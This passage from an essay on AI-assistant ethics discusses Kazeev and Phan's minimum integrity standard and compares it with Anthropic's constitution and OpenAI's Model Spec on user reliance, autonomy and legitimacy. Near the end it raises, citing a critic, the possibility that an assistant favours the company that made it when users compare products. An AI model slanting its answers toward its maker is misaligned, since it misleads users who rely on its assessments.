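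Other critics say the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment that Kazeev and Phan mistake for a neutral standard. The two admit that they argue from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the floor can be checked against something other than opinion. This reply is most persuasive for accuracy, because the share of Tomas's neighbours who repay a loan is the same whoever counts it. It is less persuasive for lawfulness. Lena's uncle may regard helping his niece as a duty, and anyone who uses a benchmark of how impersonally officials apply rules has already assumed that officials should treat relatives like everyone else.

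Local custom also affects how strict the minimum standard can be. Kazeev and Phan accept that users would abandon an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so they aim for more integrity than the surrounding society has, but less than perfection. For example, their assistant writes the pitch but refuses to include a made-up satisfied customer.

### What the companies' rules ask for

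Leading AI companies have published rules that already go beyond giving users whatever they rate highly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, accepts a user's reliance on Claude if it is the kind the person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can then just supply it. If the person has said they want to improve, Claude should take that into account.

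That test concerns reliance. For what users want more generally, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to balance several things. It should care about people's long-term flourishing, and avoid flattering them or encouraging engagement that isn't in their interest. It should also respect their right to make decisions about their own lives, and not assume too much about what they "really" want. If it disagrees with how a user wants something done, it can voice its concerns but should then help in the way the user asked. (Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is imperfect and that Claude may not always behave as they intend.)

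Under these rules, an assistant could tell Mara that being ahead will cost her 10,000 a year and then help her accept the job. It could show Tomas the repayment records and let him decide about the 1,000. The case would be harder if Tomas started asking the assistant to vet everyone he met. It would then have to predict whether he would endorse this on reflection, and his answer might depend on whether he had just been reading about fraud.

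OpenAI's rules, the Model Spec, take a similar approach. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes assistants that help users "make their own best decisions" by understanding their goals and giving critical feedback, without steering them towards an agenda. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant was meant to push back politely when a request went against the user's best interests. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how well models follow the rules, which include defaults on honesty and factuality.

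These documents support Kazeev and Phan's claim that developers already hold assistants to standards that ratings alone wouldn't produce. But Anthropic's rules also give weight to autonomy and wellbeing, which aren't part of the floor, and both depend on what each user cares about. A company that follows such rules has to judge whether a user's suspicion or concern for status is really the user's own.

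The companies also face the objection about legitimacy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) expresses the hope that more people will "help shape" AI, and Guo and Wolfe say the rules change in response to community feedback, but OpenAI still decides which feedback to adopt. Anthropic supplements its constitution with more specific guidelines, and the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* criticises the lack of clarity about what these guidelines draw on and how they rank against one another. It also raises the question of how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic would affect its answers to users who want to compare it with competitors' products. If Tomas suspects that his assistant favours the company that made it, he has good reason to look for evidence elsewhere, because that company also wrote the rules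 by which the assistant would judge whether his suspicion is a mistake.
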